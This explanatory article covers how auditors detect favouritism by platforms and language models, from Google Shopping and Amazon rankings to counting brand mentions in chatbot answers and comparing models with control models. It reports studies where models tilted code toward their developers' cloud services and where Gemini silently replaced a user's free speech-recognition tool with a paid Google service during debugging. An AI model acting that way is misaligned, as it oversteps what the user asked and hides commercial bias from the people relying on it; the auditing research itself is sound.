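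The EU's highest court upheld Google's fine in September 2024. It said that a dominant company does not automatically break competition law by favouring its own products, but that Google's conduct in this market was discriminatory (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion*, 2024). A lower court had earlier thrown out part of the Commission's decision because the Commission had not proved any effect on competition between general search engines. Proving that a platform favours someone is therefore only part of proving that it has broken competition law.

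The EU's newer Digital Markets Act requires less proof. It bars the largest platforms from ranking their own services more favourably than similar ones, and the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) attributes €460 million of the total to favouritism in search. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* reports that the decision covers services ranging from hotel listings to a solitaire game. The Commission had to show that Google offered a distinct service on the results page, that others offered similar services there, and that Google gave its own more prominence, but it did not have to show harm. Google's parent company, Alphabet, argued that direct answers in any format are part of a search engine's output, much as Schmidt had in 2011, but the Commission rejected the argument. The decision does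 not cover Google's AI-written answers, and the Commission and Google are still discussing how its principles apply to them.

### Amazon and the matched-traits test

Amazon sells its own brands alongside other companies' products and ranks them all in its search results. In 2021, reporters at The Markup collected the results of about 3,500 popular product searches and trained a statistical model to predict which product would come first. Whether a product was an Amazon brand or exclusive to Amazon was a better predictor than its star rating or number of reviews. Amazon replied that it does not favour its own brands in search results, and that the boxes promoting them were "merchandising placements", not search results.

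For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw as they shopped. Amazon's brands ranked higher than other products with similar visible traits. The boost was 30% to 60% as large as the boost from a paid sponsored position. Comparing the favouritism with something companies buy makes the result easier to interpret.

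The reasoning behind this kind of study is a matched-traits test. Suppose an auditor collects searches for batteries and finds Amazon's own brand in position 6 on average and its rivals in position 14. Some of that gap of 8 places may be deserved, because Amazon's batteries are cheaper and have better reviews. The auditor therefore fits an equation such as:

position = a + b × own brand + c × price + d × rating + e × number of reviews

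Here "own brand" is 1 for Amazon's batteries and 0 for everyone else's. The equation estimates how much each trait usually changes a product's position, and b is the difference in position between an Amazon battery and another brand's battery when all their other traits match. If b is −3, Amazon's batteries appear three places higher than their visible traits would predict.

Those three places might still be deserved. Amazon has data that the auditor can't see, such as how often customers return a product or buy it again. If customers return its batteries half as often as similar ones, a ranking that ignored ownership would also put them higher. The auditor would mistake this unmeasured quality for favouritism.

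Adding more traits can cause the opposite mistake, which is to miss real favouritism. Suppose Amazon promoted its batteries heavily for two years, and the extra sales produced thousands of reviews. An auditor who compares Amazon's batteries only with others that have as many reviews treats the results of past favouritism as evidence of merit, and may find no favouritism. The same goes for a fast-delivery badge if Amazon decides who gets one. A trait is safe to include only if the platform could not have created it by favouring the product.

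### Spotify and the outcome test

In an outcome test, the auditor measures what happens after the platform has made its choice. Economists developed the test to study discrimination in areas such as lending. If a bank holds one group to a stricter standard, the members of that group who only just qualify for a loan should repay more reliably than other borrowers who only just qualify. The auditor can therefore use repayment records to check for a stricter standard without knowing everything the bank knew about each applicant.

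Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021) applied this reasoning to Spotify in *Playlisting Favorites*. Spotify's staff rank new songs every week on the New Music Friday playlists, and people in the industry suspected them of favouring the major record labels. The researchers treated a song's position as the staff's forecast of its success and compared it with how well the song later did. Two songs in the same position on the same list get roughly the same exposure and carry the same forecast. If songs from one kind of label consistently do worse than others in the same position, the staff have been placing them too high.

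Songs from independent labels did worse than other songs given the same rank, so Spotify's 2017 rankings appeared to favour independent labels, the opposite of what critics had expected. There was also some evidence that the rankings favoured women. An auditor who tested only for favouritism towards major labels would have missed this.

An outcome test is misleading if the auditor compares averages instead of borderline cases. For example, a playlist might accept every song expected to reach at least 10,000 streams, whoever released it. Suppose the major labels' accepted songs reach 50,000, 30,000 and 10,000 streams, an average of 30,000, while the independents' reach 14,000, 12,000 and 10,000, an average of 12,000. The weakest accepted song from each group has 10,000 streams, which shows that both faced the same requirement. An auditor who compared the averages could wrongly conclude that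 the requirement was much lower for independents.

Using positions on a ranked list reduces this problem, because the staff judged every tenth-place song worse than the ninth and better than the eleventh on the same list. It helps less at the top, because a superstar's single may be far better than anything else released that week but can't rank higher than first.

The test also assumes that the platform is trying to maximise the outcome the auditor measures. If Spotify's staff wanted listeners to discover unfamiliar artists, they would accept fewer streams, and the auditor would have detected an editorial policy rather than favouritism. Events after a song joins the playlist can also distort the result. For example, major labels may then spend more on advertising, which would make independent songs in the same position look overrated.

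An outcome test could help show whether Amazon's batteries deserved the unexplained three places. If they sold as well as other batteries in the same position and customers returned fewer of them, the matched-traits test probably missed something about their quality. Running both tests is safer than relying on either one, but outsiders can rarely get the sales and returns data.

### Social feeds and access to data

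Social media feeds are harder to audit because every user sees a different one. The platform itself is best placed to audit them because it can turn off personalisation for a random group of users. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022) used an experiment in which the company had kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a feed without algorithmic personalisation. They measured how much more widely politicians' tweets spread among users with the personalised feed. In six of the seven countries they studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. The unpersonalised feed provides a baseline for any account, including one that nobody suspects of being favoured.

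Outside auditors have had less to work with since Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) used 120 fake accounts before the 2024 US presidential election and found that new accounts saw mostly right-leaning content by default. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for favouritism towards Musk himself and found that views of his posts rose by 138% and reposts by 238% from mid-July 2024, about when he endorsed Donald Trump. These increases were much larger than those for comparable accounts. X may have changed its algorithm to favour him, but Trump had also just survived a shooting, and public interest in Musk's endorsement would have raised both numbers without any change to the algorithm. Views and reposts can't distinguish between these explanations because they depend on both what the algorithm showed people and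 what people wanted to see.

*Platform-supported Auditing of Social Media Algorithms for Public Interest* (2023) argues that outside methods have been crucial for exposing harms on social media but don't generalise well, and that platforms should have to support audits. EU law now partly requires this. The Digital Services Act makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU give researchers access to data that is already public. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request internal data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to meet its duties on public data.

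This access is harder to use when the beneficiary is unknown. An application for internal data has to concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as a threat to elections or consumer protection, and specify which data the researchers need and why. Favouritism towards one political party would clearly qualify as such a risk, but a researcher who wanted to search for any company a platform might be favouring would find it harder to show that the request was proportionate.

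### What carries over to chatbots

Most of these auditors knew whom to suspect because they knew who owned the system. American Airlines owned SABRE, and Google might promote its own shopping service. Several of the methods also work when the beneficiary is unknown. Edelman and Lockwood counted only pages belonging to search engines, but they could have compared how the engines ranked every website in their results and looked for sites that ranked much higher on one engine than on the others. A matched-traits test can estimate a separate boost for each brand instead of only for Amazon's. Testing every name this way produces false alarms, and each name must appear often enough for its boost to be measured. If a brand appears in only five of 3,500 searches, its estimated boost will be mostly noise.

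Looking for unequal rules is harder to do with a language model. The Commission could show that certain algorithms applied to some shopping sites and not to others, and readers of Twitter's code could find a label with Musk's name in it. A language model's preferences are spread across billions of unlabelled weights. The closest thing to readable rules is the system prompt, but a model can favour someone its prompt never mentions, as Grok 4 did.

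Chatbots also lack a fixed ranking. Amazon lists dozens of batteries in order, so an auditor can see that a product has dropped to position 47. A chatbot may name three brands, then a different three when asked again, and the brands it leaves out have no position. The auditor instead has to estimate the share of answers that name a brand, which takes far more queries for an obscure brand than for a famous one.

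The lack of click data is a bigger problem. Someone who asks a chatbot about running shoes may buy a pair in a shop a week later, and neither the auditor nor, usually, the developer will know. Without outcomes, auditors can't easily tell a model that favours a brand from one that recommends it because it is better. They could use independent product tests instead, taking brands that a model recommends equally often for the same request and checking whether one consistently scores worse. This would be an outcome test with laboratory results in place of streams, and it would work best for products like batteries, where most buyers want the same thing and a laboratory can measure it.

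## Can counting the names in a model's answers reveal a favourite?

An auditor with no particular beneficiary in mind can ask a model thousands of ordinary questions that name nobody, extract the names from its answers, and count them after merging different names for the same entity. The auditor then estimates how often an even-handed model would mention each entity and ranks the entities by how far their counts exceed that estimate. A beneficiary can drop out of the data at any of these steps, and the final ranking won't show that it did.

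### A worked example

*Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* follows most of these steps with a pipeline called ChoiceEval. The researchers described nine kinds of user, such as the budget-conscious, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 23 questions for each kind on each of ten topics. In March 2025 they asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 all 2,070 questions, starting a new chat each time so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones.

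The models answered in free text, so the researchers had GPT-4o read each answer five times and list the answer's top five recommendations. They kept the five names that came up most often across the five readings, which removes most one-off reading errors. A person then merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". The table shows each model's favourite on seven of the topics and how often it appeared in the top five.

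| Topic | GPT | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | Samsung, 97.1% | Samsung, 91.0% | Samsung, 100% |
| Telecoms | T-Mobile, 93.2% | Verizon, 88.0% | Verizon, 85.5% |
| Electric cars | Tesla, 92.2% | Tesla, 90.7% | Tesla, 88.9% |
| Running shoes | Nike, 85.9% | Brooks, 69.8% | Nike, 72.5% |
| Laptops | Dell, 85.3% | Lenovo, 69.9% | Dell, 82.1% |
| Hotel chains | Marriott, 77.2% | Marriott, 64.4% | Marriott, 42.5% |
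| Universities | Stanford, 64.4% | Stanford, 84.6% | Stanford, 48.3% |

On average across the ten topics, each model's favourite appeared in 70% to 76% of its answers. The researchers consider this a sign of rigid preferences, because the same names came up whoever was asking. But a company can easily reach the top five when few others make the product. Anyone who lists five smartphone makers will usually include Samsung, so its appearance in 100% of answers is weak evidence of favouritism.

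The comparison between countries has a similar problem. The overall ratio was about 7 to 1 in favour of American entities, but individual ratios varied widely. In GPT's smartphone lists, American companies got about 0.7 places for every place that went to an Asian company. In its laptop lists, they got about 140 places for every one that went to a European company. Europe has hardly any large laptop makers, so a ratio that treats equal numbers as neutral was bound to be huge.

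The results for weekend trips are more suggestive. Gemini's ten most recommended cities were all American, and GPT's were nine American cities and Barcelona, while DeepSeek leaned towards Europe. The researchers contrast this with a ranking of the cities that foreign travellers visit most, eight of which are in Asia, but people usually take weekend trips close to home, so that ranking is a poor reference. The researchers asked in English, so the models may have answered as if the user were American. The researchers were in Sweden, where a recommendation for Verizon doesn't help someone choosing a phone company. A model that treats every English speaker as American does favour American companies, but telling it where the user lives might remove much of the effect.

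For the country comparison, the researchers dropped any entity that appeared in fewer than 5% of the answers on a topic, or about 10 of 207. This cutoff is reasonable for finding which countries a model prefers, but not for finding an unknown beneficiary, because it would remove a small firm that the model had raised from 0.1% of answers to 4%.

### Writing the questions

Prompts described as free of names may still contain them, which inflates the count because answers repeat the names they were given. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* used 250 questions that an earlier version of the paper described as free of brand names. The revised paper says this was false, because 55 of the questions named a brand in the study, mostly in the form "Brand A vs Brand B".

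Letting a model write the questions, as ChoiceEval did, may also build that model's assumptions into the audit. Monaco and colleagues instead started from real Italian search terms that named no brand. They randomly sampled both common and rare searches and had a model turn each into a question, such as which motorbike insurance to choose.

The questions also have to cover subjects on which the beneficiary could come up. Even then, the model may not name anyone. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) asked four models to recommend estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in several European cities. Only 25.8% of the 2,400 answers named a person, ranging from 9.3% for Gemini to 38.0% for Grok. Some models mostly recommended firms or websites instead. An auditor searching for a favoured individual therefore needs several times as many answers as one searching for a favoured brand.

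### How many answers are enough?

Asking a question once misses many of the names a model might give. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 buying questions to six models 15 times each. One answer typically contained between 62% and 77% of the organisations named in five answers. Ten answers contained about 93% to 95% of those named in 15.

Collecting more than 15 answers would probably have added new names, although the result above makes ten look nearly sufficient. For each of the five models that answered without web search, at least 43 of the 50 questions had an organisation that appeared in only one of the 15 answers.

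The software also discarded most single-word names that appeared only once among all the answers to a question, because most of these strings were ordinary capitalised words. But it also discarded GoHighLevel, a real company that GPT had listed in an answer about customer-management software. When Żatuchin dropped this rule and had a model reconsider every candidate, the typical number of organisations per question rose from 31 to 40.5 for Mistral's model. Names that appear once may not matter to a market researcher, but they are worth checking for an auditor without a suspect, and the easiest way is to ask the same question a few hundred more times.

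### Extracting and merging names

Searching the answers for names on a prepared list is simple, but it misses anyone not on the list. For the study of estate agents and other professionals, Żatuchin compiled a list of 939 people from LinkedIn. The models named only 26 of them. Software that worked without the list found 1,876 mentions of individuals, of which 128, or 6.8%, were of people on the list. The 0.5% share in the paper's title comes from dividing 128 by all 27,293 strings that looked like names, including companies and places.

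Software that extracts names makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others. Żatuchin's matching program could not recognise names that began with an accented capital, so it gave a score of zero to a Baltic car salesperson who appeared in 19 answers. It also missed all 67 Dutch people on the list whose surnames contain a lower-case word such as "van". An auditor can catch such errors by putting known names into sample sentences and checking that the software finds them, as Żatuchin did. Language models do better at extracting brand names. When Monaco and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this, a manual check of 30 answers found that 151 of the 157 extracted names were correct and that the model had missed only two.

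The auditor then has to merge the names that belong to one entity. If a model uses four names for the same firm, each in 1% of its answers, none of the names may stand out, even though the firm appears in up to 4% of answers. Careless merging can also make an entity look like a favourite when it isn't. For example, a program that counts a mention of the accounting firm EY wherever the letters "ey" appear will also count "they" and "key".

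A company and its owner can be based in different countries. T-Mobile US, GPT's favourite telecoms company in the table, has its headquarters in America, but the German company Deutsche Telekom owns most of it. T-Mobile US could therefore count as evidence of a tilt towards either country. The auditor can count both ways, by brand and by owner, but this requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

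### Allowing for fame

After merging, the auditor has a count for each entity and needs an expected count to compare it with. Monaco and colleagues' first study shows how to adjust for popularity. They asked GPT, Gemini and Perplexity 80 questions, with and without web search, posing each question both alone and after short descriptions of the buyer. They repeated each combination ten times to get the 19,200 answers, and took their 1,176 brands from those answers rather than from a prepared list.

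They then fitted a line relating how often a brand appeared to how often Italians searched for it on Google. For every tenfold increase in searches, the brand appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred when the models relied on memory, and in 0.89 more when they could search the web. Web search may have made so little difference because the models search for brands they already know. On travel questions, GPT's first search, which it wrote before seeing any results, contained 45% of the most popular brands it went on to mention and 7% of the least popular ones. Describing the buyer had more effect. When the user claimed to want to spend as little as possible, the slope fell from 0.98 to 0.80.

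An auditor can use such a line to find brands that fame doesn't explain. The gap between a brand's mention rate and the rate the line predicts is its residual:

residual = mention rate − (a + 0.87 × log₁₀(1 + monthly searches))

Here a is a constant that sets the height of the line. Suppose it is −1.5, with all rates in percentage points. A brand with 10,000 monthly searches then has an expected rate of about 2%, and one with a million has an expected rate of about 3.7%. If each appears in 6% of answers, the less popular brand has a residual of 4 points and the more popular one a residual of 2.3. The auditor would investigate the less popular brand first, although the model mentions both equally often.

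Monaco and colleagues studied the overall slope and did not rank brands by their residuals. Such a ranking would include many brands that the model doesn't favour. The rank correlation between popularity and mentions was at most 0.47 for any model and sector, which leaves more than three quarters of the variation in ranks unexplained. This is partly because people search for a brand for many reasons. Most people who search for Adidas probably want shoes or clothes, so its search count exaggerates its fame as a maker of padel rackets. A specialist such as Nox would look favoured beside it even if the model's answers only reflected knowledge of the sport.

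The choice of brands also distorts the line. Monaco and colleagues included a brand only if at least one model had mentioned it five or more times in its sector. This leaves out thousands of obscure brands that never came up and keeps the ones that models mention unusually often. The expected rate for obscure brands is therefore too high, which makes a favoured obscure brand harder to spot. The auditor could correct for this by adding unmentioned companies from a business register, each with a count of zero.

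### Comparing with human writing

Another way to get an expected count is to see how often people use the name. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) did this for all vocabulary because they wanted to stop models from overusing certain words. They had Google's Gemma 3 12B write 2,000 pieces of fiction, then divided each word's frequency in that fiction by its frequency in human text. The name "Elara" had the highest ratio, 85,513, and the next word they list, "unsettlingly", had a ratio of 3,833.

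Counting can find a name nobody had thought of, since no auditor would have put Elara on a list of suspects. But the ratios are unstable for names that are rare in the human text. Elara's ratio is 85,513 only because people almost never write the name. If it had appeared once in the human text, a second appearance would have halved the ratio. A name that never appears there has no ratio, and Paech and colleagues' software handles such words separately. Any company founded after the human text was collected would fall into that group, whether or not the model favoured it.

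The human text must also be the same kind of writing as the model's. For single words, Paech and colleagues used a general word-frequency database, and words like "shimmered" and "stammered" rank high partly because they are common in fiction. If an auditor compared a model's shopping advice with general human writing, the model would appear to favour every company that sells things. People's answers to similar questions on a forum would be a better reference.

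Characters' names also tend to repeat within a story. Paech and colleagues therefore counted a word as characteristic of a model only if it appeared in answers to at least three different prompts. When they compared 67 models, they found that the models overused many of the same words. "Flickered", for example, was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of them. Comparing the models only with each other would not have revealed this shared overuse.

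### Counting companies in code

Names are easier to count in code than in prose, because a program usually has to call an outside service by its exact name. In *The Invisible Hand*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write or edit programs for 30 purposes, such as speech recognition and cloud hosting, and analysed 591,083 answers.

When the models wrote programs from scratch, they mostly chose Google and Amazon. For speech recognition, 98.6% of DeepSeek's programs used Google. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when every provider gets equal use and approaches 1 when one provider gets nearly all of it. The median was 0.80. The index is a poor tool for finding a favourite because it doesn't identify which provider benefits, and it leaves out providers that were never chosen. If every model had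 chosen Google every time, Google would have been the only provider counted, and the index would have been 0.

Comparing individual providers with their market shares was more informative. Amazon had 32% of the cloud market and appeared in just over 30% of the code for cloud hosting, while Microsoft's Azure had 23% of the market and appeared in 2%. Market share measures spending, and the large organisations that spend most on Azure may publish little code for models to learn from. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and an auditor who looked only at the most frequent names would have missed it.

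The models also replaced services that users had already chosen. One of the researchers had asked Gemini to debug a program that used Dragonfly, a free speech-recognition tool. Gemini rewrote the program to use a paid Google service. Zhang and colleagues found 11,582 replacements (about 2%) in 571,057 answers to prompts that contained the user's own code. In a separate test, 87% of participants did not notice the change.

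Google was the most common replacement (14.9%), and models most often removed Microsoft's services (11.5%). Not all of these changes are favouritism, since many occurred when the user asked for a translation from Python into Java, where the original service may not have been available. A fairer measure would compare how often models switch users to a provider with how often they switch them away from it. A favoured provider would gain far more users than it lost, while an unsuitable tool would lose users to many different providers.

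The researchers identified services using a list they had made beforehand, with at least five services for each purpose. Their software could therefore have missed a favourite that wasn't on the list. Imported libraries appear by name in a program's code, so an auditor could instead count every import and look up the unfamiliar ones afterwards.

### Ranking rare and common names together

Whichever baseline the auditor uses, ranking names by the ratio of observed to expected mentions puts the rarest names at the top. Suppose a model mentions one firm 3 times when the auditor expected 0.1 mentions, and another 300 times when the auditor expected 150. The ratios are 30 and 2, so the first firm ranks higher, even though its 3 mentions could easily be a fluke or an extraction error.

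Drug regulators have the same problem when they search reports of suspected side effects for combinations of drug and symptom that appear more often than expected, without knowing in advance which drug is harmful. *Cardiovascular Toxicity of Carfilzomib* gives the expected count for a combination as the number of reports about the drug, multiplied by the number about the symptom and divided by the total number of reports. For a rare drug and a rare symptom, this can be far below one, so a single report produces a very large ratio of observed to expected reports. Researchers therefore use shrinkage, which pulls ratios based on little evidence towards 1.

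A simple way to do this is to assume, before looking at the data, that most ratios are near 1. A gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 2 expresses this assumption. It works as if the auditor had already seen 2 mentions of every firm and expected 2:

adjusted ratio = (observed mentions + 2) ÷ (expected mentions + 2)

The auditor then ranks the firms by a cautious estimate, the value that the true ratio has only a 5% chance of being below.

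| Observed mentions | Expected mentions | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio | 5% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 30 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| 300 | 150 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

The firm with 300 mentions now ranks first. Changing the exact method makes little difference here. *Pharmacovigilance of triazole antifungal agents* adds 0.5 to both counts and uses a different formula for the lower bound, which gives about 1.4 and 1.75. The choice of threshold matters more. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* counts a lower bound above 2 as a signal on one of its measures, and neither firm would meet that threshold.

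Shrinkage protects the auditor from flukes, but it also hides obscure beneficiaries until there is enough evidence. If the auditor collected ten times as many answers and the rates stayed the same, the obscure firm would have 30 mentions against 1 expected, and the other firm would have 3,000 against 1,500. Their lower bounds would be about 7.8 and 1.9, putting the obscure firm far ahead. A firm with a very high raw ratio but a low bound is therefore worth testing with more questions.

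### How many flags are false?

The auditor also has to decide how far down the ranking to investigate. If the model favours 20 of 20,000 entities, a test at the 1% threshold will flag about 200 others by chance. Even if the test also flags all 20, about 91% of the flags will be false.

The false discovery rate is the share of flags that the auditor should expect to be due to chance. Monaco and colleagues corrected for it with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This starts from each entity's p-value, the probability of seeing an excess at least that large if the model didn't favour the entity. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit:

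limit = chosen false discovery rate × position in the list ÷ number of entities tested

The auditor finds the last entity whose p-value is within its limit, then flags that entity and every entity ranked above it. With 20,000 entities and a false discovery rate of 10%, the limit is 0.000005 for the first entity and 0.0001 for the twentieth. If the auditor flags 20 entities, they should expect no more than about two to be there by chance.

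This deals only with chance. If search popularity is a bad guide to fame in some market, the expected counts for that market's brands will be wrong, and collecting more answers will make the errors look more significant. In a very large audit, most of the flags could come from such errors.

### Resampling by prompt

Treating each answer as separate evidence also makes p-values too small. Żatuchin's study of professionals had 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tended to agree on whether to name anyone, with a correlation of 0.258, so they contained less information than 2,400 independent answers would have:

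effective number of answers = 2,400 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.258) ≈ 407

Correcting for repeated prompts can change the conclusion. When Żatuchin compared nine English questions with their exact translations into local languages, the models named a person in 36.7% of the English answers and 15.6% of the local-language answers. If all 360 answers were independent, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance would be about 7 in a million. Allowing for the repeated prompts raises that probability to 7%.

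A simple solution is to resample whole prompts. The auditor draws 80 prompts at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, and keeps every answer to each prompt drawn. Repeating the draw a thousand times and recalculating the mention rates each time shows how much the rates depend on the choice of questions. If a firm's high count comes from one question, its rate will vary widely, because some draws will leave that question out and others will include it several times. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) points out that translations of the same question are not independent either, so the auditor should keep them together in each draw.

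### Favouritism that doesn't change the count

Some favouritism affects what a model says about an entity rather than how often it comes up. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* counts a brand as mentioned even if the answer criticises it or only includes its name in a web address. Monaco and colleagues read some of their answers and found no negative mentions, so ignoring tone may matter little for shopping advice, but it matters much more for politicians and states. A model could mention two candidates equally often while describing one candidate's achievements and the other's scandals. Scoring the tone of each mention would help, but the auditor would then need a baseline for tone too.

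A model can also help a company by leaving out its main rival. Suppose a model stops mentioning a hotel chain that used to appear in 40% of answers, and five other chains each gain 8 percentage points. An auditor who looks for shortfalls as well as excesses, as with Azure, will notice the missing chain. But the auditor can't tell from the counts alone which of the five chains the model was meant to help, or whether somebody only wanted to hurt the missing one.

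Counting works worst when the favouritism is confined to rare situations. Suppose a model recommends a particular insurer every time a user mentions having just moved house, and 0.1% of insurance questions mention this. If the insurer otherwise appears in 2% of answers, its overall rate rises to only about 2.1%. The auditor would need roughly 80,000 answers to distinguish that from chance, even if they already suspected that insurer. Among users who had just moved, its rate would be 100% and a few dozen answers would be enough, but the auditor would have to think of counting those users separately.

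## What does comparing one model with others reveal?

A high count means little unless the auditor knows what count to expect, and search popularity predicts that badly for many names. The auditor can also estimate the expected count by asking the audited model and several control models, which have no known tie to the entity, the same questions. For each name, the auditor then subtracts the controls' average rate from the audited model's rate.

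The main advantage of this method is that it cancels out any preference the models share because something is famous. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, point out that the training data of different models overlap heavily, often including Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. If Nike's fame leads every model to recommend it in 70% of answers about running shoes, subtracting the other models' rate from the audited model's removes all 70 points, and the auditor doesn't have to decide how much fame should count. Any remaining difference comes from chance or from something particular to the audited model, such as its developer's choices in training.

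Comparing a model with itself shows how much its scores vary by chance. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had models score the same presidential actions twice a day. Two runs of the same Claude or Gemini model differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average, while different models mostly differed by 0.67 to 0.88. Two settings of Claude Opus differed by 0.38, about as much as two runs of either setting, so that gap is not evidence of a real difference between them.

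The auditor also has to access every model in the same way. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, GPT-4o favoured its own name on its public website but not through the API, the interface that programmers use, possibly because the API version lacked information about which model it was. An auditor who tested one model on its website and another through its API could mistake an effect of the interface for a difference between the models.

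### Why one overall distance is too blunt

The simplest comparison would reduce two models' answers to one number. Total variation is a common choice:

total variation = ½ × the sum, over all names, of the gap between the two models' rates

Total variation runs from 0, when the models give each name at the same rate, to 1, when they never give the same name. Suppose each answer names one of 5,000 firms, and one firm gets 3% of the audited model's answers and 1% of the controls'. The other firms together lose the 2 percentage points that this firm gains, so the total variation is ½ × (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02. This is close to 0 even though the audited model names the firm three times as often as the controls do.

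Sampling noise can easily hide a distance that small. If all 5,000 firms were equally likely to come up, two batches of 1,000 answers from the same model would have a measured total variation of about 0.83, because few firms would appear in both batches. Better tests subtract this noise. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that the number of answers such a test needs from each model grows with the larger of these two quantities:

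n^(2/3) ÷ d^(4/3) and n^(1/2) ÷ d²

In these expressions, n is the number of names and d is twice the total variation distance. With 5,000 names and d = 0.04, the two quantities are about 21,000 and 44,000, so the auditor would need about 44,000 answers multiplied by a constant that the proof does not specify. Even then, the test would show only that the models differ and would not identify the firm.

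Testing each name separately is cheaper here because the firm's whole gain falls on one name. The usual test divides the gap between two rates by the typical size of a chance gap:

z = (rate 1 − rate 2) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the average of the two rates (2% in this example), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers. With 1,000 answers from the audited model and 1,000 from the controls, z is about 3.2. If the models treat the firm alike, a gap that large has a probability of about 0.0014. This would be convincing for a firm the auditor already suspected, but among 5,000 names about seven would show a gap that large by chance. A strict correction for 5,000 tests requires a z of about 4.4. With 4,000 answers on each side, z rises to about 6.4, well above that threshold.

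The audited model has to mention even a very obscure beneficiary a minimum number of times before the comparison can detect it. If the controls never mention a firm and both sides give the same number of answers, the audited model has to mention it 18 times for the difference to pass the same correction. That is a rate of 0.45% in 4,000 answers.

Some tilts are too weak to show up in any single name, such as a small preference for each of 300 firms. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, developed a test for this situation, in which two tables of counts differ slightly in a few unknown categories. It checks whether there are too many small p-values. Among 5,000 names that the models treat alike, about 50 should have a p-value below 0.01. If 90 do, the excess in standard deviations is:

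√5,000 × (0.018 − 0.01) ÷ √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 5.7

The test repeats this calculation at many cutoffs and keeps the largest result. An excess of 5.7 is good evidence that the models treat some names differently, but about 50 of the 90 names are there by chance. To find the beneficiaries, the auditor could check whether the 90 share something, such as an owner or a country, and then test that group on new answers.

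Comparing the full text of answers is a worse way to detect favouritism than comparing names, because most of the difference between texts is style. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to guess which of five 2024 chatbots had written an answer, and it was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Shuffling the words hardly reduced its accuracy, so word choice alone can identify a model. A large distance between two chatbots' texts is therefore almost no evidence of favouritism.

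Text distances are more useful for checking whether two services run the same model, which is the purpose of *Model Equality Testing* (2024), but they can fail there too. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test usually failed to detect when a provider had replaced a small model with a compressed copy, and that the distance between two copies of the same model could be quite large.

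### Do coding models favour their developers' services?

The most thorough comparison with control models so far concerns programming. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, VIBench, to test whether models write code that uses their own developers' services. In each of its 20 scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, a program must call an outside service. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Alibaba offer a suitable service for every scenario, and IBM does for most.

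Each scenario contains four tasks, and the researchers posed each task in three formats: a plain request, a program with gaps to fill, and a request followed by a list of suitable services in random order. They gave each prompt to 13 models five times, which produced 15,600 pieces of code. Ten of the models had a tie to one of the five providers. The researchers treated OpenAI and Microsoft, whose cloud offers OpenAI's models, as one provider. The other three models, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 3 and Grok-4.1 Fast, were controls.

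Software then identified the provider from the libraries and web addresses in the code. If a piece of code used two providers, each got half the credit. For each scenario, the researchers took the share of a model's code that used its own provider and subtracted the three controls' average share for that same provider. They averaged these differences over the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, used Google in 47.0% of its code. The controls used Google in 32.0%, 33.7% and 18.9% of theirs, an average of 28.2%, so Gemini's tilt was 18.8 percentage points.

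The table gives the results in percentage points. In the agentic tests, the model used software tools to create ten files, four of which did the same jobs as the direct tasks.

| Model | Own provider | Direct code | Agentic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Microsoft/OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | Alibaba | +3.1 | not tested |
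| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | IBM | +2.6 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | Microsoft/OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 0.0 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| Nova-2 Lite | Amazon | −13.8 | not tested |

The first six models had a statistically significant tilt towards their own provider in direct code, as did all seven models in the agentic tests. IBM's tilts look small only because other models hardly ever use IBM. Granite 4.0 H Small chose IBM in 3.2% of its code, 16 times as often as the controls, which chose it in 0.2%.

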